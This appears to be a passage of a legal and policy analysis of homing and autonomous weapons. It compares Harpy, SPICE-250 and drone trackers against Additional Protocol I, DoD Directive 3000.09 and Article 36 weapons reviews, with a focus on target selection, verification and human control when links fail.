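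Under the guidelines, operators should identify the target again in real time during the attack, reassess proportionality and keep watching for civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if there is any doubt about the target's status or the presence of civilians. This is stricter than Article 57(2)(b), which requires them to do so only if it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. Where feasible, crews should also help enemy soldiers surrender to a drone by using it to pass on instructions. They should make every effort not to attack anyone who has expressed an intention to surrender.

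A human has to control both an autonomous system's choice of target and the moment of engagement. Crews should not use these systems in densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, and preferably only where they know how many civilians are present, can monitor the scene continuously and can intervene. If communication fails, the system should automatically return, shut down or neutralise itself.

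That last provision is hard to reconcile with terminal guidance, whose main purpose is to continue the attack when communication fails. One could argue that it does not apply, because the guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a tracker that follows a pilot's mark only carries out the engagement. States negotiating in Geneva have considered a similar exclusion for targets that people choose. On this reading, the safe-mode rule might cover a Hornet or a ZIR drone that finds its own targets, but not a drone with VGI-9.

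Some of the conflict remains even so, because the rules on watching the target apply to all unmanned systems. A pilot whose screen has gone blank cannot identify the target again or suspend the attack. If losing the link triggers the checklist's emergency modes, they are also a problem for any drone meant to keep flying through jamming.

A pilot can come closest to following the guidelines by checking the target again, handing control to the drone as late as the jamming allows, and doing so only where nobody could plausibly reach the target in the time that remains. If the last 300 m are jammed, that time is 12 seconds. Someone on foot could cover about 17 m in 12 seconds, and the warhead's blast radius adds to the distance that must be clear. The guidelines require the operator to keep watching, but they set no limit on how long a drone may fly once watching is impossible.

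## Harpy and SPICE-250: where homing on a target becomes choosing one

When a Ukrainian pilot marks a truck and hands control to a tracker, the pilot has chosen the target and the software only has to stay on it. Other weapons are launched with a description of a target and find an object that fits it. Two Israeli weapons, Harpy and SPICE-250, help show when a guidance system stops carrying out a person's choice and starts choosing the target itself. This depends as much on how a crew uses the weapon as on its design.

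### A missile fired at a chosen radar

The HARM that landed in Sofia is a useful baseline because the pilot fired it at one particular radar. Sari argues that the seeker of such a missile makes it more accurate but does not select the target. In a 2025 paper for the Geneva talks, which Sari quotes, the United States similarly stated that operators generally use lock-on after launch when they expect the seeker to find the target they intend to strike.

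The missile may still home on a second radar of the same type if one is transmitting nearby, much as the Harpoon near Hawaii homed on a freighter, but the pilot would regard this as a mistake. A weapon is carrying out a person's choice if hitting a different object that fits the target profile would count as an error. If it would count as a success, the person has chosen only a kind of object, and the weapon selects the individual one.

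### Harpy: any matching radar in the area

Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area before it attacks. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), designed it to destroy air-defence radars and advertises on its website that a crew can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

Before launch, the crew programs Harpy with an area to search. Once there, it circles, listens for radar signals, and compares each one with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives at the transmitter without anyone confirming the target. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

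Weapons are designed this way because air-defence radars move and often transmit only briefly. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, describe Harpy as a widely accepted example of an autonomous weapon. Their longer study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, quotes a description of early weapons of this type as meant to "hit targets that you know are there, but not exactly where". *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a product page from IAI's American partner Palladyne AI, says Harpy's missions can last up to nine hours, though Sari cites an older estimate of 2.5 hours for the search. The two companies plan to make and market Harpy for the US Department of Defense, according to OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026).

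By the test above, Harpy chooses its target. Its crew wants it to hit any hostile radar in the area, including one that arrives after launch, so there is no single intended radar for it to miss.

Few people would say that a landmine chooses its targets, although it too destroys whatever fits its profile. Sari distinguishes it from Harpy because a mine only reacts when someone sets it off, while Harpy searches for candidates and compares them with its library. The British organisation Article 36 instead groups the two together. Its 2019 paper *Target profiles* separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as shells, from weapons that apply force to a "what", which include mines, some guided missiles and Harpy.

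Article 36's grouping is useful for thinking about control, because neither a soldier laying a mine nor a crew launching Harpy can say exactly what the weapon will hit or when. But the grouping puts Harpy together with a missile fired at a radar that a pilot has already found, so it can't show where humans stop choosing the target.

### SPICE-250: an assigned target, and perhaps another

The Israeli company Rafael makes SPICE-250, a glide bomb with a 75 kg warhead and a range of 100 km. It navigates without satellite signals by comparing its camera's picture with stored images of the terrain. In June 2019, Rafael announced that it had tested software that lets the bomb recognise types of target.

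Valpolini (2019), in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, reproduces the company's account of how the bomb works. The pilot selects a type of target and assigns a target to each bomb. The bomb then flies to the area using its own motion sensors. As it gets close, its software recognises the target and the bomb homes in, with or without a person supervising.

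If "a target" means one particular vehicle, a human still chooses it, but other accounts leave some doubt. FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* mentions only that the pilot selects a target type before launch. It quotes Gideon Weiss, a Rafael marketing executive, as saying the bomb can "make out a target with no human involvement". Egozi writes in *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael's Precision Strike Reach* that operators define a target type and location for each weapon.

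A type and a location identify one vehicle only if no similar vehicle is there when the bomb arrives. At an assumed 200 m/s, the bomb takes more than eight minutes to fly 100 km. In that time, a truck moving at 50 km/h can drive about 7 km, and another truck of the same model may take its place.

A reporter asked Weiss whether the software would choose a secondary target if it could not find the one the pilot had selected. According to C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), he answered that this was a matter of "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". The article adds that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added in an upgrade if enough customers wanted it. The bomb probably did not have this function in 2019, but Rafael seems to have seen no technical obstacle to adding it and to have left the decision to buyers.

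Either a person or the software can choose a secondary target. If the pilot instructs the bomb to hit one particular launcher, or a second particular launcher if the first has gone, a person has chosen both. But if the pilot instructs it to hit any other launcher, the software chooses which one, and SPICE-250 then does roughly what Harpy does, using a camera.

A person can still intervene if the link works. Weiss said that operators using video from the bomb can abort the attack or assign another target until a few seconds before impact.

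### Who performs each part of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks, which lets us compare these weapons without arguing about whether a machine "decides". He derives the tasks from the wording and history of Article 57. The Protocol's rules on doubt, for example, make sense only if attackers assess how reliable their information is. And because the duty to verify concerns "the objectives to be attacked", someone or something must confirm that this object is the one the weapon will strike.

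Sari analyses Harpy and an imagined mission in which SPICE-250 searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. He has no record of anyone using the bomb that way. The table also includes the two cases in which people choose the individual target beforehand.

| Task | Anti-radar missile fired at a chosen radar | Harpy | SPICE-250 with an assigned target | SPICE-250 searching an area (imagined) |
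|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People find the radar; the seeker follows its signal | People supply the signal library; Harpy detects the signals | People find the target; the camera finds it again | People supply the profiles; the bomb detects candidates |
| Assessing reliability | People | People set the required confidence; Harpy tests each match | People; the software tests whether the view fits | People set the required confidence; the software tests each candidate |
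| Classifying the object in law | People, for this radar | People, for a class of radars | People, for this object | People, for several classes |
| Confirming that this is the object to strike | People, before launch | Harpy | People, before release; the software has to find the same object | The software, which also ranks the candidates |

People do the legal classification in every column, but for Harpy and the imagined mission they classify a category before the weapon has found any member of it. Whether that classification applies to the object the weapon hits depends entirely on whether the weapon matched the object to the category correctly.

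In the imagined mission, the software also has to divide the attack among several candidates and track the chosen object until impact, tasks that Harpy's crew can largely avoid. If the tracker switches to another vehicle before impact, the confirmation no longer applies to the vehicle being attacked.

### Why a radar signal is a better guide than a picture

An air-defence radar is a military objective because its transmissions help the enemy find and shoot down aircraft. Harpy homes in on those transmissions, so it detects very nearly what makes the radar a lawful target. Sari calls Harpy's matching of the signal a direct application of the crew's legal classification. The match also stays current during the dive, because Harpy breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

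A camera cannot detect that a vehicle is a rocket launcher in the same way. Like the recognisers on Ukrainian drones, the software looks for shapes and proportions typical of launchers. Sari calls these proxy features, because they stand in for the facts that matter in law. An inflatable decoy or a burnt-out launcher can have the right shape, and a tarpaulin can hide the shape of a working one.

The proxies' reliability depends on the images. Weiss told C4ISRNET that recognition is more robust when the data are more representative of the target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* warns that weapons using machine learning may be "brittle", working reliably only where conditions match the training data. An enemy can quickly change those conditions by repainting vehicles or adding metal cages to them.

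Sari also raises a concern about software that adjusts its own profiles, because it would change what counts as a target as well as apply a category that people had set. The published accounts of SPICE-250 describe software that learns before the strike, and a plan by Rafael to use recordings from earlier launches for later updates. They do not describe software that adjusts its own profiles.

Radar signals are also an imperfect way to identify targets. A cheap transmitter can imitate an air-defence radar, and if an army used a commercial navigation radar to watch a coast, its signal would resemble a fishing boat's. More importantly, a radar beside a school transmits the same signal as it would on an empty hill, so the signal carries no information about the surroundings. Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but it would not abort if a bus stopped next to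 the radar.

### Crossing the line without a new design

Depending on its release settings, the same missile can home on a target the crew has chosen or select one itself. Sari notes that if a crew widens the settings of a homing missile so that its seeker may accept any member of a class within a search area, the missile starts to resemble Harpy, even with the same seeker and software. The crew fires without having found a particular radar and accepts whichever one the missile finds.

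A larger area also makes errors more likely, even if the software is just as accurate. The share of matches that are real targets is

c = s × n / (s × n + f × m)

where n is the number of real targets in the area, m the number of other vehicles, s the proportion of real targets that the software recognises and f the proportion of other vehicles that it mistakes for targets. Suppose the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers. If a crew sends the bomb to a farmyard containing one launcher and two lorries, 98% of matches will be correct. If it lets the bomb search a whole district with four launchers and 400 lorries, only 47% will be.

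The crew can reduce false matches by setting a higher confidence threshold for an attack, but the bomb will then pass over more real launchers. Article 36 describes the same trade-off for target profiles in general. Narrow profiles can fail to match the intended target, and crude ones require tighter limits on where operators use the weapon.

More time has a similar effect, because other objects can arrive. A missile that searches 10 square kilometres for one minute leaves little opportunity for an unexpected radar to switch on. A loitering munition that searches 1,000 square kilometres for 2.5 hours covers 100 times the area for 150 times as long. If unexpected radars switch on at random, the expected number is 15,000 times larger. Rafael's longer-range SPICE 250 ER keeps the same recognition software and can fly at least 150 km, 50% farther than the original. At the same speed, a full-range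 flight takes 1.5 times as long, so a moving target could be anywhere in an area 2.25 times as large when the bomb arrives.

A weapon chooses its own target when it searches a wide area and no person confirms what it finds. IAI also makes Harop, which can spend nine hours looking for targets with a camera. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes it as under "human-in-the-loop mission control", with an option to abort. If an operator looks at the vehicle Harop has found and approves the attack, the operator has chosen that vehicle, however large the search area was.

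Some weapons can be set to attack with or without human confirmation. Mini Harpy, which weighs 50 kg and is related to both weapons, has a camera as well as a radar seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets. IAI's website offers operation with a person in the loop or full autonomy "as an option". One Mini Harpy could therefore need a person's confirmation to attack while another from the same launcher chose its own target.

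This makes it hard for outsiders to check how a weapon was used. Bode and Watts describe a dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2. A UN panel appeared to say that the weapon had attacked fighters in Libya autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs every mission, but it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Examining a wrecked munition would show what it could do, but probably not which mode the crew had selected.

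### Why verification stays open after launch

Suppose a crew expects enemy radars in an area and launches Harpy towards it at noon. At two o'clock, a radar truck drives in, raises its antenna and starts transmitting. At launch, the crew could check that this type of radar was a lawful target and that no friendly unit nearby used it, but not whether that particular truck was a lawful target, because the truck had not arrived.

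Sari concludes that when the machine finds the individual target, verification cannot be complete at activation. The duty to verify applies to a specific object, and at launch there is not yet one to confirm. His conclusion conflicts with the Red Cross's position that people should finish the legal assessment before they activate the weapon.

One could reply that a crew can assess every strike the weapon might make. In a stretch of desert with no civilian transmitters, the crew might be confident that anything Harpy hits will be a hostile radar with nobody else nearby. Sari's reading of the wording is still persuasive, because the crew would be predicting what Harpy will hit, not confirming that a particular radar is there. That confirmation adds little in the desert, but it adds much more in a port or a suburb, where many objects transmit and people live beside them.

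Sari does not conclude that such weapons are unlawful. Article 57 places the duty on people, but he thinks it doesn't forbid them from using a machine for parts of it. Software can implement the rule on doubt by withholding an attack when its confidence is too low. Other things being equal, people must do the checking themselves where that is feasible and they would do it better. Otherwise, he would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four tasks, provided the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

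That goes well beyond Harpy, whose crew still classifies the targets. It also depends entirely on what counts as sufficiently capable. Sari acknowledges that turning such principles into performance standards will take a lot of work.

Other duties remain unfulfilled for the same reason. A commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm against the value of a radar without knowing which radar it is and what stands next to it. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) also requires the attacker to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If Harpy detects one radar on a hill and another beside a block of flats, that rule may favour attacking the one on the hill, but Harpy's library contains no information about nearby buildings.

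### Three ways to judge proportionality

Sari sets out three ways to deal with proportionality when the weapon finds its own target, and each has a serious cost.

The crew can bring a person back into the attack by having the weapon send back what it has found, so that someone can decide whether the strike is acceptable. Sari objects that this slows the attack, which matters against a radar that may transmit for only a minute. It also requires a link that works close to enemy jammers. SPICE-250 can send its operator a picture, but Harpy homes on radio signals, so someone judging its target would need images from another aircraft or a satellite, recent enough to show who was there.

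Automating the judgment instead would avoid the delay, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI systems cannot yet make the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. He also expects weapons to carry far less computing power than a headquarters. Even with better software, the weapon would need to detect civilians, estimate how many the warhead would hurt, and have a current estimate of the military value of destroying the radar. That value can change within an hour, for example if the air raid that the radar threatened turns back.

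The third option is to program the weapon to disengage whenever civilians may be affected, so that no proportionality judgment is needed. This is technically easier, but Sari warns that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. He adds that avoiding all harm to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding harm to civilians, since there are buildings almost everywhere people live.

A rough calculation shows how much usefulness is at stake. If buildings are scattered at random, the chance that none stands within a distance r of the target is

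p = e^(−βπr²)

where β is the number of buildings per square kilometre and r is in kilometres. Suppose the weapon must break off if any building stands within 50 m. In farmland with 20 buildings per square kilometre, it could attack about 85% of its targets. In a village with 500, it could attack only 2%, and an enemy who knew the rule would park the radar in the village.

Harpy could follow such a rule only by using a map loaded before launch, because its seeker cannot detect a house. The map would keep Harpy away from the village but would not show a family that had stopped its car beside the radar.

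## The Pentagon's rule for homing weapons: Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on developing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions, distinguishes weapons that home on a chosen target from weapons that choose their own. Most homing missiles fall into the first, less regulated group, including many that nobody can stop after launch. The directive is neither a statute nor a treaty, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or any other government.

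### Which version applies

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a new version under the same title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, called the new version the first major update since then in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged. The new version drops the word "human" before "operator", but this makes little difference because it also defines an operator as a person.

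A third version is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, orders the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no new text seems to have appeared by early December, though this is uncertain. Congress may also legislate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. For now, the 2023 text is the best guide to American policy.

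### Two definitions and the acquisition basket

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, so the same weapon can meet both definitions. The Harpoon near Hawaii locked on to a ship that nobody had selected, but the pilot intended it to hit only the hulk. In such cases, the directive goes by the intention. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software provides the terminal guidance but an operator keeps control over which targets to select. The software may also find and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.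 A Ukrainian drone that follows a pilot's mark would be semi-autonomous.

The directive then adds fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions, provided their users rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" of the basket containing no targets except those an operator selected at the moment the seeker switches on. Crews can meet this condition with the precautions already described for the Harpoon, such as firing from closer range.

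The word "maximize" sets no minimum, so a crew that has done its best may comply even if the result is poor. The condition applies to one moment, so it does not cover a later search by a seeker that has lost its target behind smoke. It also concerns only other targets in the basket, so it does not cover a person standing beside the right truck.

The definitions give the following results for weapons described earlier, with a ship's defensive gun added for comparison.

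| Weapon | Category | Reason | Senior review before US forces could field it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire guided by laser | Outside the directive | An operator guides it by hand | No |
| Drone that follows a pilot's mark | Semi-autonomous | The pilot selects the target | No |
| Harpoon fired at a located ship | Semi-autonomous | Tactics should keep other targets out of the basket | No |
| Automatic ship's gun against incoming missiles, with a supervising operator | Autonomous | It selects what to shoot at | No, because of an exemption for defence |
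| Harpy searching an area | Autonomous | It selects the individual radar | Yes |
| Mini Harpy with both modes | Autonomous | One mode needs no confirmation | Yes |

The labels describe who selects the target, not who can stop the strike. The ship's gun counts as autonomous even though an operator can switch it off while it is firing. The Harpoon counts as semi-autonomous, but nobody can recall it. With most semi-autonomous weapons, no person stays involved until impact.

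How people use a weapon can also change its category. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. Its operators reportedly still approve each attack, so in practice it is semi-autonomous.

### Who reviews and tests the weapon

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it is fielded, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 version, calls the process "incredibly rigorous". It adds that the policy neither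 bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, which remains true of the 2023 version.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. The main exemption is for systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. Another covers systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

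Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review. Officials only have to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. This gives everyone involved in a purchase a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label, and Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

Both categories require the same testing, and both need a legal review. The services must check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. They must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI software with new data. If the software changes after the initial operational tests, they must test it again to confirm that its safety features still work. If developers retrain a tracker every few weeks on new footage from the front, the services could have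 to test it almost continuously.

The directive leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research chief and doesn't itself set an error rate that a weapon has to meet. A sensible test of a tracker would be to drive several identical trucks across its view and count how often it ended up following the wrong one, but the directive doesn't specifically require this.

### What a weapon may do when communications fail

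The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications, only a broader provision that also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Testing, training and procedures must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

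A weapon therefore does not have to break off its attack solely because it loses the link. If a drone loses its video 300 m from a marked truck but is still tracking the truck, it is doing what the pilot intended and may continue. This rule is more permissive than the safe-mode rule for autonomous systems in the Ukrainian guidelines.

If the tracker then loses the truck behind smoke, the drone can no longer get input from the pilot, so it must end the attack. It may not select another truck on its own, because the pilot selected only one. A missile that flew beyond its intended area, as the HARM did into Bulgaria, would also fail to meet the provision.

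This works only for constraints that the weapon can detect. It can enforce a limit of 30 seconds or two kilometres with a clock and a position sensor. A commander may also intend that no civilians be near the truck, and the directive's phrase "environmental and operational constraints" is broad enough to include that. But a tracker that follows the outline of a vehicle cannot detect whether civilians are near it.

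### Human judgment when nobody can intervene

The directive is best known for requiring weapon designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the phrase. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

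If a missile can't be recalled, its operators must exercise their judgment before launch. They choose the target, the weapon, the moment and the seeker's settings, and predict what will be in the area the seeker searches. Because the requirement covers "the use of force" rather than each second of the flight, a weapon can meet it even if nobody can stop the weapon after launch.

The crew therefore needs to know the weapon well. The directive requires training so that operators understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. A pilot who doesn't know that the software will search for a similar truck after losing the marked one has not really decided what to attack. The pilot also needs to know roughly how long the drone will fly alone and how far away the seeker can detect a target.

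Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's AI principles. One of these, which is harder to reconcile with fire-and-forget, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". No one can deactivate a drone while its radio link is jammed. The Pentagon could reply that onboard software can disengage the weapon, since the principle does not require a person to do it. Software can do this when the tracker detects that it has lost its lock, but not when the tracker has drifted onto the wrong vehicle without detecting the error.

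The principles may also have limited effect in practice. Eisner (2026) reported that a congressional watchdog had found Pentagon projects, including some weapons, that did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included work on target recognition.

The next version of the directive will have to address the same difficulty. The White House memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Under a literal reading, an AI-guided drone stops being controllable when its link fails. But the words "as needed" are somewhat open to interpretation, and the memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, so the Pentagon will probably not read the definition as a ban on such drones.

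### A marked truck that joins a column

Suppose a crew spots a military truck alone on a country road and fires a lock-on-after-launch missile at it from 15 km. The missile flies at 250 m/s for a minute, while the truck covers about 840 m and catches up with 11 others of the same model. When the seeker switches on, all 12 trucks are in its search area. If it can't tell them apart, it has a one-in-twelve chance of picking the right one.

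The crew could not have known this at launch, but it could have estimated the risk. The chance that the missile hits the selected truck is

P = 1 − c + c / (k + 1)

where c is the chance that a column is in the basket when the seeker switches on and k is the number of other trucks in it. The formula assumes that the selected truck is in the basket too, and that the seeker always hits something. If the crew has watched a quiet road and puts c at 5%, P is about 95%. If columns use the road all day and c is 50%, P falls to 54%.

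The missile, its seeker and its software are identical in both cases. The shot on the quiet road comfortably fits the definition of semi-autonomous, even if the unlikely column turns up, because the definition depends on the tactics, not the result. Hitting the wrong truck would be what the directive calls an unintended engagement. The shot on the busy road is hard to defend as semi-autonomous, even if the crew maximised the probability as far as conditions allowed. A crew that expects to hit the wrong truck nearly half the time has selected something closer to "a truck on this road", and the directive states that a general class of targets does not count as a specific target group.

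So the classification depends on a forecast about the scene. Officials classify the missile before development and again before fielding, assuming that crews will use certain tactics. The crew makes the forecast years later, with a minute of flight ahead. The directive links the classification to the forecast by forbidding combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, to use a weapon outside its category without specific approval. On the busy road, this rule should stop the crew from firing, or at least make it wait for the truck to leave the traffic. But the decision depends on the crew's own estimate of c, which outsiders can seldom check.

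A commander could avoid the problem by selecting the whole column. The directive allows this if the column is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. Any truck in the column would then be a correct hit. By the same rule, Blaker's statement that the Argentines had fired at the carrier battle group would make the Exocets semi-autonomous, even though the seekers locked onto Atlantic Conveyor. But the commander has to select the column before the attack. If a crew approved only one truck and it then drove in among 11 others, the approval does not extend to those 11, some of which might belong to a grain merchant.

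Selecting a group as a target creates a separate problem if the group scatters. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. The answer would depend on whether anyone had kept track of the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone followed one tank from the formation to a hedge, that tank is still a selected target, but a tank that the swarm finds by itself may never have been part of the formation.

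The group definition works best for stationary targets. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to the same article, operators selected groups of targets on their screens, and the drones' onboard software could then identify and rank targets, even without a radio signal. Parked aircraft are unlikely to mix with civilian traffic in the last minute of an attack.

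### The American case in Geneva

The United States presented its view of homing weapons in a September 2025 working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.6, for the group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the passage Sari quotes from paragraph 20, which covers homing munitions, the United States writes that operators generally use lock-on after launch when they expect the seeker to find their intended target.

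On this account, American policy treats such weapons differently from Harpy because the seeker only has to find a target that a person has already chosen.

The passage sets a looser standard than the directive, however, because it depends on what crews expect to hit rather than on what they do to keep other targets out of the basket. A crew may expect to hit a target because it has watched the road for an hour, or only out of habit. The Navy pilot near Hawaii presumably expected the Harpoon to find the hulk. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions, and a crew that uses lock-on after launch without expecting to hit any particular object is using its missile much as Harpy's crew would.

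### Decades of use before launch-and-leave drones

The best argument for the American position is historical practice. Armed forces have used homing weapons since the Second World War, when navies introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Crews have since fired heat-seeking, radar-guided and anti-radar missiles in many wars, usually with no way to call them back, and states have not treated that as making the weapons unlawful. If the law required a person to be able to intervene until impact, it would rule out most of them.

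Defenders of the directive can fairly conclude that people can exercise legal judgment before launch. They can add that the basket condition usefully directs crews' attention to the area where the seeker will search, which is where the preparations near Hawaii failed. A rule requiring a live link would also be of little use against an enemy with jammers, and might lead crews to use unguided weapons, which miss more often.

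This record is good evidence that homing weapons can be lawful as a class, but weaker evidence that the ways crews now want to use them are lawful. Most of the older weapons were built to hit warships, aircraft, tanks and radars, which are military objectives by nature and often operate well away from civilians. A drone with a tracker can follow a pickup through a village, and the pickup may be a lawful target only while soldiers are unloading it. A drone with Ukraine's ZIR system may also fly alone for about two minutes, while a short-range anti-tank missile may fly for only a few seconds. Long use also doesn't prove that each strike was lawful, since few outsiders have been able to investigate what a homing weapon hit and why.

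### Civilians beside the right truck

The main objection to the basket condition is that it doesn't protect someone who walks up to a correctly tracked target. If a child reaches the targeted truck ten seconds before impact, the tracker is still on the right vehicle and no other target is in the basket. The weapon therefore meets the condition and remains semi-autonomous, even though it may kill the child.

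Other parts of the directive do apply to such cases. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", and the services must design both categories of weapon to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must also follow the law of war, including the rule on proportionality. A defender of the directive could argue that this is enough, because a weapons policy does not need to repeat the law on targeting.

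This reply is weak because the directive does go further for autonomous weapons. Before one enters development, senior reviewers must verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Semi-autonomous weapons don't go through this review, so they aren't subject to that check. The distinction would make sense if a person could watch over a semi-autonomous weapon until impact, but nobody can do that with fire-and-forget weapons. If a drone homes in on a truck for 20 seconds, a passer-by is in the same danger whether a pilot marked the truck or the drone found it.

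The Pentagon could use the overdue update to close much of this gap by extending the check on non-targets to any weapon that flies for more than, say, ten seconds with nobody able to stop it. This would not affect most short-range anti-tank missiles. Long-range missiles and many cheap drones would need the extra check, which would delay purchases that the White House memorandum is meant to speed up.

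## How weapons reviews test guidance that acts after release

A homing weapon that does not go through the Pentagon's senior review still needs a legal review, known as a weapons review. Before the weapon enters service, a state's lawyers decide whether its forces could use it lawfully and under what conditions. The review is also a chance to measure how often the seeker homes in on the wrong vehicle, before its errors can hurt anyone.

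### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under any international law that binds that party. Because of the word "some", finding one lawful use does not complete the review. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) argues that reviewers must also identify the unlawful uses and restrict the weapon accordingly.

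Article 36 binds more than 170 states, among them Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel are not parties but review their weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that the article has become customary law. Buchan also sees problems with the case for custom, partly because so few parties seem to comply. But he thinks all states have a narrower duty, which follows from their promise in the Geneva Conventions "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law. Under that duty, a state has to check a weapon against IHL before fielding it, but can wait until the weapon is finished. For guidance software, waiting could make changes more expensive, since a lawyer who sees the design early can ask for a timer or a self-destruct function while it is still cheap to add.

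Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. Colonel Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, describes the usual steps in *A Functional Approach* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point. Reviewers decide whether the item needs a review, whether any treaty specifically bans or restricts it, and whether it falls under the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. They may then apply national policy. They do not normally consider distinction, proportionality or precautions, which depend on the particular attack and are the commander's responsibility.

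A drone with a tracker passes these steps easily, because no treaty bans it, its warhead is ordinary, and a pilot can aim it at one particular truck. But the steps hardly test the guidance. A tracker that often switches vehicles in traffic would still pass, because it can hit the right truck in an empty field and so is not indiscriminate by nature.

The review also leaves it to the operator to verify each target. Sari notes that an operator who sends a weapon against a preselected target must do this before launch. Even if reviewers find that a tracker reliably stays on a marked truck, only the operator can find out whether soldiers are unloading mortar rounds from it.

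Armies buy machine-vision kits to use close to enemy forces, so normal use includes jamming, smoke and traffic, and tests run only in a clear field would not represent it. Reviewers can ignore deliberate misuse, but a departure from the instructions can become expected use. If the instructions say to hand over control at 400 m and units routinely do it at 800 m, a state that knows this can hardly call 800 m unexpected.

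### Reviews in Australia, the US Army and Britain

Australia's guide to legal reviews of weapons, dated 10 April 2024, pays particular attention to software. It explains the traditional steps and adds a separate analysis for new technology. For autonomous weapons, it extends the review from the first design to use in the field. According to Buchan, the guide allows a reviewer to approve a weapon with restrictions, by finding it "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Legal officers carry out the reviews. An earlier instruction, which the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom-of-information rules, requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision gate of a project and to obtain a review before a new or materially modified weapon enters service.

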